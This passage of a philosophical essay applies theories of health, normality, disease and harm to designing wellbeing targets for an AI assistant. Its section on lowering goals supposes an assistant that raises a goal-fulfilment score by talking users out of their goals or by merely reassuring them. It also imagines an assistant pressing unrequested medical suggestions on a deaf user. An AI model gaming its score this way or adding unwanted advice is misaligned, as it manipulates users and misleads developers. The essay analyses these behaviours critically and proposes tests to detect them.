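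But the definition of happiness makes the standard depend on desires again. If being happy means believing that life is roughly as one wants it, someone who wants less needs less to be happy. Most of the difficult cases for the theory come from this dependence.

### The bereaved woman's vital goals

On the holistic theory, the woman's 4.8 hours of sleep don't settle anything until we know her vital goals. Here are four that she might have:

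| Vital goal | Effect of the short nights | Verdict on her health |
|---|---|---|
| To go back to her job as a coach driver | She is too tired to drive safely | Clearly reduced |
| To keep the house | She can deal with the bank, but slowly | Slightly reduced at most |
| To mourn her husband with the late-night prayers of her faith | The prayers are the reason she is awake | Not reduced |
| To finish the book she and her husband were writing | She can't concentrate for more than ten minutes | Reduced, if this continues |

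Her neighbour sleeps 7.0 hours, exactly the average, but wakes too muddled to teach the classes her happiness depends on. The neighbour's health is therefore reduced. Neither verdict requires a reference class, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether mourners should have their own.

Nordenfelt also says, sensibly, that a healthy person can be unhappy because a loved one has died. Sharing her life with her husband may have been the woman's most important goal, and she can no longer reach it. But she can still be healthy by Nordenfelt's definition if the death counts as a change in her circumstances rather than in her abilities.

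However, the assistant has to learn much more about her. A developer can get the average sleep of women her age from a survey, but the assistant would have to ask about her job, her faith and her plans to find out whether sleeping 4.8 hours matters to her. She came for help with a letter and may reasonably resent the questions. An auditor would also find the verdict harder to check, since it depends on what would make one person happy over many years.

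Hundertmark objects that second-order abilities are the wrong ones to test. People can overcome many health problems, for instance with physiotherapy. If a six-week course would restore the woman's sleep, and she is able to take it, she already has the second-order ability to sleep well. The definition therefore seems to imply that her health is fine even while she needs the course. Nordenfelt could answer that recovering is different from learning a skill. That is plausible for a broken bone, which heals by itself, but psychotherapy often works by teaching people skills. A developer would do better to record both what a user can do now and what she could learn to do.

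We also have to specify the standard circumstances. If employers normally gave widows three months' leave, the coach driver wouldn't have to drive next week, and her short nights would matter less. Venkatapuram worries that local customs would then determine who counts as healthy, and points to places where "standard" patriarchal norms lead to the avoidable deaths of many women and girls. In *Standard Circumstances and Vital Goals*, Nordenfelt (2013) replies that standard circumstances don't determine anyone's vital goals. That answers part of the objection, since a woman still needs safety even if her society ignores that need. But the circumstances still affect whether she counts as able to reach her goals, and someone has to decide which circumstances are acceptable.

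### People who want too little or too much

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nordenfelt himself raised the problem that theories defining health by a person's goals count people with very low ambitions as healthy just because they are easy to satisfy. For example, a man whose lungs are failing may now want only to sit by the radio, and be content because he can. Nordenfelt's own theory sets a minimum by giving everyone the goals necessary for survival, so to count as healthy the man must be able to eat and keep warm, whatever he says he wants. Above that minimum, though, Nordenfelt holds that many vital goals vary between individuals, so he can't use a universal list to show that this man should want more.

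Thomas Schramme's example of Lily raises the opposite problem. Lily has spent her whole adult life trying to become an accomplished high jumper, and her failure leaves her angry and sad. If success is one of her vital goals, she can't reach all of them, so she isn't completely healthy. Schramme finds this absurd because she has no disease. He thinks a theory of health should prevent people from treating every disappointment as a medical problem. Nordenfelt recalls that audiences at two insurance medicine conferences similarly worried that his theory would count far too many conditions as diseases.

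Nordenfelt replies that health is a matter of degree, from complete health to complete illness, so Lily's health is slightly reduced but she isn't ill. Venkatapuram answers that such a scale needs thresholds, and that it is unclear how Nordenfelt would set them. The reply also doesn't resolve the odder part of Schramme's objection, that Lily could improve her health by giving up her goal, even though nothing in her legs or lungs would change.

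Another possible reply is that a vital goal has to be necessary for minimal happiness, and very few careers are. If Lily could be minimally happy as a coach, then jumping was never one of her vital goals, however much she wanted it. This removes the counterexample, but the same reasoning applies to the bereaved woman. If she could be minimally happy without driving coaches, being too tired to drive would no longer reduce her health, and the assistant would lose a good reason to help her.

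### Does health become the same as wellbeing?

Nordenfelt defines health as whatever ability a person needs to be happy, but he denies that this makes health the same as wellbeing. He thinks a definition should preserve the distinctions that ordinary language makes, and he criticises the World Health Organization's definition for coming even closer than his own to equating health with happiness. He imagines a dying woman who is happy because her family is with her and she expects to meet God. She is very ill by his definition, since her happiness doesn't restore the abilities she has lost.

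The two ideas therefore differ whenever luck affects the outcome, but they overlap a lot. Being able to keep friends, earn a living and enjoy a book can all be necessary for minimal happiness, and so can all be part of health. Such a broad definition of health is a serious drawback for a medical insurer, but it may suit a developer with a wellbeing target, provided that the assistant doesn't describe every unmet goal as a health problem.

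Hundertmark argues that the link between health and happiness fails in both directions. People with serious health problems can reach their goals by adapting or getting help, so happiness doesn't require health. In a catastrophe, even the healthiest people might not reach minimal happiness, so health doesn't guarantee it. Nordenfelt can answer that health depends on what people could do in standard circumstances, but Hundertmark doubts that abilities in imagined circumstances can guide decisions in real ones. This is a fair point about the tenant. Perhaps she could sleep if her rent were affordable, but an assistant has to help her while it isn't.

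### Idealised goals, broader capacities and fixed lists

Some philosophers have tried to keep health tied to goals while avoiding the problem of low ambitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kenneth Richman replaces a person's actual goals with those she would choose if she were perfectly rational and had complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings. The man by the radio would presumably want more if he knew what treatment could do for him, and Lily might aim at something else.

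The repair makes health even harder to distinguish from wellbeing, as the encyclopedia points out, because a good life is commonly defined as what a fully informed person would want for herself. For an AI system, the practical problem is worse, because nobody can interview the idealised Lily. A system that claimed to know her wishes could overrule the real Lily on almost anything, and the real Lily could not prove it wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses a milder idealisation, what a person would "endorse on reflection", which at least lets the person do the reflecting.

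Caroline Whitbeck loosened the connection instead. She defined health by the physical and psychological capacities that support a person's goals, projects and aspirations in a wide variety of situations. Being able to breathe easily helps with nearly any plan, so the man by the radio is unhealthy even if his present plans need very little breath. Lily is healthy because her body would support many other ways of living. This seems the most useful revision for an assistant, which can protect someone's sleep, concentration and mobility without knowing exactly what she will do with them. But the definition is imprecise, because it doesn't say how many situations are enough or how to compare a loss of memory with a loss of mobility. It may also miss a capacity that matters greatly to one person and hardly at all to others, such as a violinist's fine control of her fingers.

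Venkatapuram would take the goals from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which she proposed as the minimum for a life of human dignity. They include living a normal lifespan, bodily integrity, emotional attachments, play, concern for other species, and control over one's political and material surroundings. On his view, health is the ability to achieve a sufficient level of all ten. Lily is therefore healthy but disappointed, and someone who lacks a basic capability is unhealthy even if she is cheerful.

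A person can't satisfy Nussbaum's list by wanting less, and an auditor could check much of it. But it makes health depend partly on politics. A citizen of a dictatorship has little control over her political surroundings, and it seems wrong to call her unhealthy for that reason alone. Nussbaum presented the list as an account of dignity, with health as only one item. Nordenfelt objects that many vital goals are individual and so don't belong on a universal list. The bereaved woman's late-night prayers might come under a general heading about imagination or attachment, but an assistant couldn't tell from that heading that it should leave her evenings alone.

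### Adapting to disability and hardship

The man by the radio is invented, but many people do change their goals after a serious loss. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published *The disability paradox*, based on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders often assume that such lives are miserable. The people who were doing well tended to describe a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relationships with others.

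In *Health, Well-Being, and Quality of Life*, Lalumera (2025) reports that people who have never been blind or deaf often rate these conditions as more debilitating than people who live with them do. She also cites research in which carers of chronically ill patients often reported a worse quality of life than the patients did. Patients may adapt over time and rely on their carers for what they can no longer do, while the carers become exhausted. A system that considered only the patient's goals would miss the strain that meeting them can put on carers.

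Long-term studies are less encouraging. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas published an analysis of German and British surveys of the same people before and after they became disabled. Their wellbeing fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. This is compatible with the interviews, since someone whose satisfaction falls from 8 to 7 out of 10 may still call her life good. Albrecht and Devlieger showed that many disabled people live well, but Lucas's evidence is better for judging whether people lose any wellbeing when they become disabled, because he could compare the same people before and after.

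Philosophers disagree about how to interpret people's adaptation to illness or disability. Elizabeth Barnes argues that it can be a rational reassessment of one's life and not just a way of coping. On her view, a person who becomes paraplegic and builds new relationships and ambitions may have learned something that outsiders don't know. Lalumera accepts that this can happen, but thinks medicine should keep a standard that doesn't move with people's preferences. She has amblyopia, a condition in which one eye never develops normal vision, and now regards her eyesight as normal, but she doesn't conclude that doctors should stop treating amblyopia in children. Patients also get used to the discomfort of chemotherapy, which is no reason to stop trying to reduce it. Lalumera thinks successful adaptation is a good reason to let a patient decline treatment, but not obviously evidence about the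 condition itself.

Her position works well for an eye condition but is harder to apply when people have adapted to injustice. Venkatapuram observes that our choices depend on the options we think we have, and a woman who has never been allowed to study may not list education among her goals. Her goals may fit her life as well as the paraplegic man's fit his, so measuring fit can't distinguish the two cases. One would have to know how each person came to have their goals. The man had lived both of the lives he compared, while the woman knew only one, and other people gained from her not wanting more.

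### Health as adaptability or lived experience

Some accounts make the ability to adapt part of health itself. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem thought that a healthy organism can tolerate changes in its environment and cope with new situations. *On the Nature of Health*, Nordenfelt's main book on the subject, names him as an influence. In 2011, the Dutch physician Machteld Huber and colleagues proposed replacing the WHO definition with "the ability to adapt and to self manage" in the face of social, physical and emotional challenges. On these accounts, even if the bereaved woman is managing now, her health depends on whether she could cope with another setback, such as a cold or a demand from the bank.

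These accounts work well for people with chronic illnesses, who can count as healthy if they manage their condition well. However, they don't specify how large a challenge someone should be able to meet. They could also wrongly shift responsibility onto the person who has to adapt. If a landlord stops heating the building, a tenant who wears a coat indoors has adapted, but she still needs the landlord to restore the heating.

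Havi Carel defines health as the experience of feeling at home in one's own body, so someone with a serious disease can be healthy if she has adapted to it. Carel accepts that this changes the ordinary meaning of the word. The usual objection is that a person can feel completely at home in a body with an undetected tumour. Svenaeus has a similar view but offers it as a complement to biology. He describes illness as the experience of a body that hurts or resists what one is trying to do. An assistant could learn from both that a watch can't record how a night felt. The bereaved woman's watch would show 4.8 hours of sleep whether she found her wakeful hours peaceful or lay there with her heart racing.

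Thorell stays closer to biology. Her 2023 position, "subjectively salient naturalism", resembles naturalism but allows values to help justify how a theory makes health measurable. It also doesn't require the resulting categories to exist in nature independently of human interests. She offers it as an account of scientific concepts, not as a guide to action. A developer could still borrow its structure by choosing to measure sleep because people care about being alert, then measuring it the same way for everyone. The woman's own goals would affect what the assistant does about the result, but not the result itself.

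### Learning goals without lowering them

An AI system that people talk to every day can change what they want. If its target is based on their vital goals, it could meet the target by lowering those goals, which is often easier than helping people reach them. Doctors have the same problem in a much milder form.

If a developer scores an assistant by the share of a user's goals that she can reach, the assistant can score higher by persuading her to give up goals than by helping her reach them. The bereaved woman has the four goals in the table and can manage only the house and the prayers, so the score is 2/4, or 50%. If the assistant helps her sleep well enough to drive again, the score rises to 3/4, or 75%. If it instead persuades her that she is too old for coaches and that nobody will read the book, she has two goals left and can reach both, so the score rises to 2/2, or 100%.

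The system could do this without intending to. If a developer trained it to raise the score, training could reward any way of speaking that made users expect less, including gentle remarks about acceptance. If the score measured whether the user believes her goals have been met, the system could also raise it just by reassuring her. Nordenfelt's focus on ability offers some protection against this, since telling the woman that she is fit to drive doesn't make her fit.

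One solution is to record the goals at the start and keep them fixed, but people have good reasons to change their goals. A list from last year might include the woman's plan to travel with her husband when they retired, and it would be cruel for an assistant to keep pursuing it. The system could also lose points for being honest. If Lily asked whether she could still reach the Olympics, a truthful answer might lead her to stop trying, which would count against the system if her goals were fixed.

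Instead of using a percentage, a better rule might give the assistant one point for each existing goal that a user becomes able to reach with its help, and nothing when she drops a goal. Helping the woman drive again would earn a point, but talking her out of driving would not. The developer would also have to exclude goals the assistant had suggested, or the assistant could earn points by proposing easy ones. This rule would remove the direct reward for lowering ambitions without punishing honest advice. It wouldn't stop the assistant from discouraging people for other reasons, such as finding that resigned users are easier to please.

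A developer could test for that by randomly assigning some users an assistant that never comments on their goals unless they ask, and giving the rest the ordinary version. After six months, someone other than the assistant would ask both groups what they hope to do in the next few years. If users of the ordinary version hoped for less but were no better informed about their chances, the assistant would probably be lowering their goals. The developer couldn't learn this from satisfaction scores, which might well be higher among those users.

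## Deciding whose values count and for what purpose

A trial might show that an assistant lowers people's hopes, but someone would still have to judge whether that is bad for them. Users, relatives, doctors and developers may disagree. Normativists think judgments like this are part of what makes a condition a disease, but they differ over whose judgment matters. Rachel Cooper looks mainly to the person who has the condition, Shane Glackin to what is morally right, and Quill Kukla to the wellbeing of society as a whole.

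### Three accounts that put values first

Cooper (2002) holds that a disease is bad to have, unlucky and potentially treatable by medicine. Varga, Latham and Machery explain these three criteria in *Health and Disease: Experimental Philosophy of Medicine* (2026). Whether something is bad to have depends on the person's own experience, so a man who is sterile and longs for children has a disease, but a man who chose a vasectomy does not. Being unlucky roughly means being worse off than most people of the same sex and age. This excludes ageing and the weak human sense of smell, though both may be bad for us. The requirement that medicine could treat the problem excludes extreme poverty.

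Each condition causes problems. If the first man comes to regret his vasectomy, he acquires a disease without any change in his body. An illness that most old people have doesn't make any of them unlucky by Cooper's definition. And under the third condition, the list of diseases grows whenever doctors learn to treat something new. A developer should be especially wary of copying this third condition, because a wellbeing target that covered every misfortune an assistant could relieve would expand with each upgrade to the assistant.

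Cooper's account also seems to imply that the bereaved woman has a disease. Her grief is painful, she is unluckier than most women her age, and a doctor could probably dull the pain with drugs. Cooper could reply that grief is not a bad thing for the woman to have when her husband has just died, but then whether she has a disease depends on whether she agrees.

Glackin's 2019 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two questions about any condition. The constitution question is what the condition physically consists in, and the status question is what makes that physical state a disease. Biologists can answer the first by finding scar tissue in a woman's fallopian tubes. The answer to the second depends on values, because the scar tissue counts as a disease only given certain facts about what is good or right. Similarly, a banknote consists of paper and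 ink, but it counts as money only because of the laws on currency.

According to Kukla's 2014 definition, something is a health condition if and only if medicalising it would be best for our collective wellbeing, given our resources and situation (quoted in Veit, 2025, *Health and Disease Concepts Cannot Be Grounded in Social Justice Alone*). Medicalising a condition means giving health professionals and institutions a substantial role in understanding, identifying, managing or relieving it. Poor nutrition among low-income children could then be a health condition even if biologists regard it only as a cause of disease. Kukla leaves the theory of justice open, so that libertarians and consequentialists can both use the definition.

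### Telling the sick from the poor and the disliked

All three accounts face the usual objection to normativism, that it can't explain what makes some misfortunes medical. Cooper admits that it is hard to say when someone is badly off, but points out that moral philosophers face this difficulty throughout their work. The encyclopedia replies that she has addressed the wrong difficulty, because the hard part is distinguishing medical ways of being badly off from other ways without mentioning malfunction.

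Others have tried to do this. John Harris proposed that a disorder is a harmful condition that emergency-room staff would be negligent not to remedy if they could. Taken literally, his test would require them to teach the local language to immigrants who are worse off without it. Lawrie Reznek suggested listing medicine's drugs and operations, but doctors also prescribe drugs, such as the contraceptive pill, to people with no disease.

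Glackin denies that there is a problem. He thinks a normativist can justify treating some conditions as medical and others as social or legal just by saying that this is morally right. His reply gives the right result for the tenant who is behind with her rent, since it would be wrong to send her to a doctor instead of a housing adviser. But it helps only people who already know what is right. If a developer wrote "treat a problem as medical when that is morally right" into a target, the AI system would have to decide for itself which problems those are.

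Veit argues that any purely normative account is self-defeating, using Kukla's as his example. His first reason is that people disagree about justice, so Kukla's definition would extend that disagreement to health. A strict religious majority could use the definition to justify classifying opposition to its religion as a mental disorder, on the ground that treating dissenters promotes collective wellbeing. Kukla could answer that the majority would be wrong about wellbeing, but the dissenters could not use the definition to show this, because it doesn't specify what justice is.

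His second reason is that medicine would change to fit the definition. People developed medicine's tools mainly to deal with disease. If every problem that medicine could usefully address counted as a health condition, researchers would build tools for those problems too. The new tools would let medicine address further problems, which would then count as health conditions, until every injustice was one. Kukla could stop this by holding medicine's tools fixed, but that would rule out improvements that supporters of the definition would want, such as better hormone therapies for transgender patients. Kukla could also require that a health condition involve a dysfunction, but the account would then be a hybrid.

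This second argument seems weaker against medicine than Veit believes. Kukla asks whether medicalising a problem would be best, not just whether doctors could do some good. Even doctors with far better tools would probably relieve poverty less well than money does. The argument is stronger against a general-purpose AI assistant, which can write to a landlord, explain a diagnosis and keep someone company. A target that covered whatever it would be best for the assistant to address might include nearly everything in a user's life. The developer would have to set a limit separately, for instance by restricting the assistant to problems that users raise.

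### Drapetomania and homosexuality as test cases

Normativists and naturalists both cite Cartwright's diagnosis of enslaved people who ran away and American psychiatrists' decision in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder as support for their views. Normativists argue that values shaped both, since the diagnosis suited slave owners and the psychiatrists were responding to moral arguments from activists, not to a new discovery. Naturalists reply that the concept of disease was always factual and that prejudice had led doctors to misapply it. On their account, the activists made psychiatrists notice that they had never had good evidence of a malfunction.

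Drapetomania is the easier case for naturalists, who can say that nothing had gone wrong in the enslaved people who fled. It is hardest for a purely descriptive account, on which a disease is whatever a society medicalises. As Veit points out, this account allows that drapetomania really was a disease in its time and place. Normativists can avoid this result by appealing to correct values instead of local ones. Kukla, for example, can say that medicalising escape was never best for collective wellbeing.

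The normativist explanation also covers a variation that naturalists find awkward. Suppose the people who fled had fear responses far weaker than the statistical norm. Boorse might then have to accept that they had a dysfunction, though he would deny that anyone had a reason to treat it. Cartwright would still have been wrong in the way that matters most, because the problem was slavery, not the wish to escape it. An AI system could make a milder version of this mistake even with accurate data. If a worker's stress is far above average because her manager bullies her, a system that aims for normal stress might teach her to put up with the bullying.

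Homosexuality is a harder case for naturalists, because whether they count it as a disease depends on their theory of function. According to the encyclopedia, no theory of human biology or psychology that is even moderately correct traces homosexuality to a malfunction. Yet Boorse, a naturalist, suggested that it might be a disease. A naturalist who agrees with him can't describe the 1973 decision as the correction of a factual error.

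Reznek holds that we had to judge homosexuality bad before we could call it a disease, but that we could overturn the diagnosis by discovering that it develops through a normal psychological process. The encyclopedia replies that, in this case, values only draw attention to a possible disease, and biological facts determine whether it is one. This criticism of Reznek is fair, but the psychiatrists of 1973 didn't wait for biological evidence, and Spitzer never decided whether there was a dysfunction. So the normativists seem right about how the decision was made, though that doesn't settle what would have justified it.

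Developers could use both episodes to test a target before release. They could give the system the majority opinions of 1850 or 1960 as its "community values" and see whether it tries to cure a user of wanting to escape slavery or of being gay. They could then repeat the test with only data on what was typical, because a target could pass one version and fail the other.

### When atypical function is only a difference

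Some philosophers of disability question the step from "atypical" to "worse". Ron Amundson wrote in 2000 that "Diversity of function is a fact of biology", and argued that dividing human variation into normal and abnormal has no firmer basis than dividing people into races. Elizabeth Barnes argued in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a disability is a "mere difference", comparable to sexuality or gender, and not a "bad difference". She accepts that a disability can have bad effects. A deaf person misses out on the sound of music, for example, but it doesn't follow that her life is worse overall.

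A developer could accept either of these claims without the other. Amundson denies that biology supplies any norm. That seems too strong for ears, since we can say what an inner ear does and when one has stopped doing it. Barnes's claim is about value, so someone could agree with Boorse that a deaf woman's ears are dysfunctional and with Barnes that she is no worse off.

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if disability were a mere difference, it would seem permissible to cause it, for instance by deafening a baby. Barnes had already answered in 2014 that it can be wrong to change someone drastically without her consent, and that the change can be hard to adjust to, even if she ends up no worse off. This is more convincing for an adult, who would have to rebuild her life, than for a newborn. Tom Shakespeare, who studies disability, disagrees with activists who blame all the disadvantage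 of disability on society. He argues that some impairments involve pain and fatigue that would limit people however society was organised.

A woman who has been deaf from birth and uses sign language might ask an assistant to write to a conference organiser about an interpreter. A system that aimed to bring users up to typical function would classify her hearing as far below the norm. It might write the letter but add information about cochlear implants, or offer to help her practise lip-reading. On Barnes's view, what she lacks is an interpreter, and the assistant can help her most by writing a persuasive letter.

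The critics' arguments don't support the extra suggestions either. Even if it is wrong to deafen a baby and deafness is a disadvantage on average, this woman knows far more about being deaf than the assistant does, and she asked about something else. She has almost certainly heard of implants, so she would mainly learn from the suggestion that the system treats her as a problem to solve.

Barnes's view shouldn't stop an assistant from helping people who do want to hear. A man who loses his hearing at sixty and asks about hearing aids should get a good answer without a lecture on deaf culture. Asking what the user wants settles both cases, but it doesn't settle what to tell hearing parents who ask about an implant for their deaf baby, because the baby is the person most affected and can't answer. The developer then has to rely on some view of deafness. A reasonable compromise might be to give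 the parents both the medical evidence and what deaf adults report about their lives, while remembering that adults who have adapted to deafness can't tell them everything about the alternative.

### How people use "normal", "healthy" and "disease"

In *The Nature of Health and Disease in Clinical Settings* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Alan Love and the physician Steven Stovitz describe a common disagreement. Doug, who is fifty, has less energy than he used to and is convinced that something is wrong, but all his tests are within normal limits. Love and Stovitz think that most patients, like Doug, lean towards normativism and that medical training pushes clinicians towards naturalism. They base this on experience, not a survey. Experiments suggest that the division depends more on which word people use than on who is speaking.

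"Normal" seems to mix facts and values. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Each participant was randomly assigned to estimate the average, ideal or normal amounts. Participants put the average amount of television at about four hours and the normal amount at about three. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal in 14 of the 20 cases, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

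The ideal had a modest effect on what people called normal. Judgments of the average alone explained 93% of the variation, and adding judgments of the ideal raised this to 96%. Bear and Knobe had also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. Still, the result favours Hacking over Boorse on how ordinary speakers use the word "normal".

People judge health by more than the absence of disease. Varga and Latham described two women to American participants. Mila is active and feels great, but a test shows that she has coeliac disease, which has never troubled her because she never eats gluten. Luca has no disease, but she is sedentary and all her test results are close to abnormal. About 82% of participants called Mila healthy, and 76% thought her healthier than Luca. Danish medical students answered similarly, at 92% and 83%, but they had not yet practised,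 so experienced doctors might answer differently. In a Dutch survey, policymakers and physicians took a narrower, more biomedical view of health than patients did.

People apply "disease" more as a naturalist would. Machery told participants about islanders with purple eyes, and varied how common the eyes were, whether other islanders disliked them, and whether they impaired colour vision. Only the impairment made participants more willing to call purple eyes a disease. Similarly, social workers were more likely to diagnose a mental disorder in a young person who behaved badly when they read that the cause was an internal dysfunction rather than a bad environment.

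Values do affect judgments of dysfunction when the condition is mental. Participants judged that an infertile man's reproductive system had a dysfunction whether or not he wanted children, but they were much more likely to say that a man with ADHD had a dysfunction of attention if he minded having it. This may be because the description of infertility mentioned a physical fault and the description of ADHD did not. Moral disapproval also affected participants' judgments, even for a physical condition. When Varga, Latham and Machery described people with anxiety or erectile dysfunction, participants were more willing to call the condition a disease if the person was evil than if he was ordinary or saintly.

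### What a language model may have learned

Language models learn these words from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habits. This is an inference with little direct evidence. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for 36 quantities. For 24 of them, the first number was on the ideal side of the average.

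That looks like Bear and Knobe's result, but many of the numbers make no sense. For calories in a day, the model gave an average of 2,400 and an ideal of 2,000, and its first numbers averaged 3.7. This counted as a shift towards the ideal because 3.7, like the ideal, is below the average. For hours of sleep, the first numbers averaged 3.2. The model seems to have given a number near three for many of the questions, whatever they were about.

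A second experiment is more convincing. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model the weekly hours of 100 people, graded by how healthy each amount was. The model reported the average accurately, but the first number it gave shifted towards the healthier amounts. Newer models may behave differently, and the grades in the prompt make the ideal unusually prominent.

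To test whether moral disapproval affects a model's judgments of disorder, a developer could give it the same sleep record many times, attributed half the time to a hospice volunteer and half to a convicted fraudster, and compare how often it suggests a disorder. To make the model less likely to blend the average with the ideal, the developer could leave the word "normal" out of the target and ask separately what is typical, what is desirable, and what evidence there is of harm.

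### Choosing a concept for its purpose

If people use these words in several ways, a developer might do better to choose a meaning than to search for the correct one. Peter Schwartz argued in 2007 that the medical sciences don't share one general concept of disease coherent enough to define. He recommended treating philosophers' definitions as proposals for new concepts, and accepted that different medical purposes might need different ones.

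Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy*, adds that besides finding the concept that best serves a goal, one must ask whether the goal is more important than others it conflicts with, and whether the people who set it were entitled to do so.

A health measure can suit one purpose and not another. Researchers on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1971 to 1982, tried to measure health broadly, including social participation. As Lalumera points out, such a broad measure would record the loss of a loved one as a decline in health, even if the mourner's body and mind were unchanged. That might be useful for studying what damages lives across a population, but it would mislead an AI assistant deciding whether the mourner should see a doctor. A later questionnaire, the SF-36, mostly left out social life, but it can give people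 with fractures worse scores than people with leukaemia. Those scores might be useful for arranging help at home, but they would be a poor guide to who needs treatment first.

Goals can also conflict. Huber's definition of health as the ability to adapt and self-manage was meant to include elderly and chronically ill people. Lalumera imagines a poor immigrant mother with chronic bronchitis who keeps working nights as a cleaner and says she feels fairly well. A young man with the same illness and a secure job in northern Europe stays at home and feels unable to cope. By Huber's definition, the mother seems healthier. But she keeps working because she has few alternatives, so a system that used this definition would overlook the person who most needs help. A developer has to decide whether it matters more to count chronically ill people who cope well as healthy or to identify those who keep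 going only because they have no choice.

Lalumera gives no formula for ranking such goals and accepts that some may not be comparable. A developer could then use several concepts, if the target specifies which one applies to each decision. Barnes, however, argues in a 2023 book that health has biological, moral, political and personal sides that no single account can capture, but that separating them loses the connections between them. For example, the cleaner's bronchitis, her poverty and her claim to be well all help explain one another. An assistant that assessed her lungs in one module and her job in another might miss those connections.

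### Making the value judgments open to challenge

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies the science of wellbeing, has proposed a procedure for research that can't avoid value judgments. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Using this assistant improves wellbeing" is a mixed claim, because an experiment can test whether the assistant raises scores on a wellbeing questionnaire but can't establish that the questionnaire measures a good life. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making such claims, but to make the value judgments explicit, check whether people disagree about them, and consult the people the claims affect.

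She and Mark Fabian have also argued that those people should help define measures of wellbeing. Lalumera doubts that this holds for every concept that contains a value judgment, since nobody thinks terrorists should help define "terrorist". The case is much stronger for wellbeing, as Cartwright's example shows. A procedure that required him to consult enslaved people, and not just their owners, would have exposed the flaws in his diagnosis immediately.

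A developer could follow these proposals by answering some questions in writing before release. The answers below are invented examples for the assistant that helps the bereaved woman with her letter.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which decision will the target guide? | Whether to mention sleep or mood when the user hasn't asked about them. |
| What value judgment does it contain? | Short sleep is a problem if the user minds it or if it puts someone in danger. |
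| Who might reasonably disagree? | Doctors who would want to raise it sooner, and mourners who would never want to hear about it. |
| Whom did we consult, and what did we change? | Bereaved people, counsellors and family doctors. We removed automatic sleep tips. |
| Whose view decides in a conversation? | The user's, except in an emergency. |
| Which differences will the system not try to correct? | Deafness, unusual hours and religious ways of mourning. |
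| How can a user object? | She can turn off remarks about her health, and a named team answers complaints. |

The question about consultation is the easiest to answer dishonestly, because a developer can choose agreeable people or ignore what they say. Asking what changed as a result of the consultation makes this harder to hide. A developer may also consult only the majority. Most bereaved people might welcome a gentle remark about sleep, while a minority who keep vigil at night might find it insulting. The minority would lose a vote, but the developer could still give them a setting that stops the remarks.

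## Writing "avoid harm" as a formula with a default

A complaints team can correct an assistant only after it has replied. For the assistant to avoid doing harm in the first place, its developer needs a definition of harm that software can apply before each reply. Since 2022, computer scientists have proposed several mathematical definitions. Each requires a baseline, which the researchers leave to whoever uses the formula to choose.

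### Being worse off than otherwise

The formulas build on the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely discussed philosophical account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off overall without it. Suppose the bereaved woman talks to the assistant until midnight and then sleeps badly. Whether the conversation harmed her depends on how she would have fared without it, not on how other women sleep. It harmed her if she would otherwise have phoned her sister and slept well, but benefited her if she would otherwise have lain awake alone and slept even less.

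Two well-known problem cases for the account involve Batman. In the first, he considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman seems merely to have failed to benefit him. The account likewise implies that an assistant that wrote the woman's letter and ignored her sleep would harm her if a remark about sleep would have helped.

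In the second case, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause does its damage before another can.

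### Harm relative to a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the account into a formula that compares what the agent did with a default action, which the person measuring the harm has to choose. For a new drug, the default might be a placebo. For a negligent doctor, it might be what the clinical guidelines require. Choosing a default resolves the golf clubs example. If the default is that people keep their own clubs, Batman took the default action and harmed nobody. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

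The formula also needs a causal model, a set of equations for what would happen to a person under each action. The model includes hidden features, such as an allergy, that make people respond differently. If the agent takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm relative to the default action *ā* is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = ∫ *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)} d*y*′

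Here *U* is the person's utility, meaning how good a result is for her, and *y*′ is an outcome the default action might have produced. To calculate the harm, we use what actually happened to update the probabilities of her hidden features, then work out how likely each outcome would have been under the default. For each outcome that would have been better for her, we take the difference in utility, and for the rest we count zero. The harm is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. To judge an action in advance, we also average over the outcomes it might have.

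Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it, so 80% of patients survive with either treatment.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm is then the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated. For treatment 1 this is 0, because the treatment has no effect on the patients who die after taking it. For treatment 2, half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

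| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who survive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row illustrates a general theorem. An action's expected utility minus that of the default always equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, because it will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

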